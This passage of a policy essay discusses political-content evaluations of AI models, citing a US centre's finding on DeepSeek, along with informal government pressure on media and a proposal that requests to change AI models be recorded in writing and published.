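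The American centre has run into the same difficulty. In 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. An AI company's customers may want to know that, but it is a judgement about political content, and the centre's own minister had just complained of censorship. There would be uproar if a British institute graded American models on their politics.

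A legal ban on censorship also does little to prevent informal pressure. Section 326 of America's Communications Act of 1934 denies the Federal Communications Commission the power to censor broadcasts, but its chairman still threatened action over Jimmy Kimmel's remarks.

Legislators could make such pressure harder to apply by requiring an AI overseer to put in writing every request to change a model and to publish it after a delay, with real security secrets removed. Users as well as the developer should be able to challenge a request, because the developer may prefer to comply.
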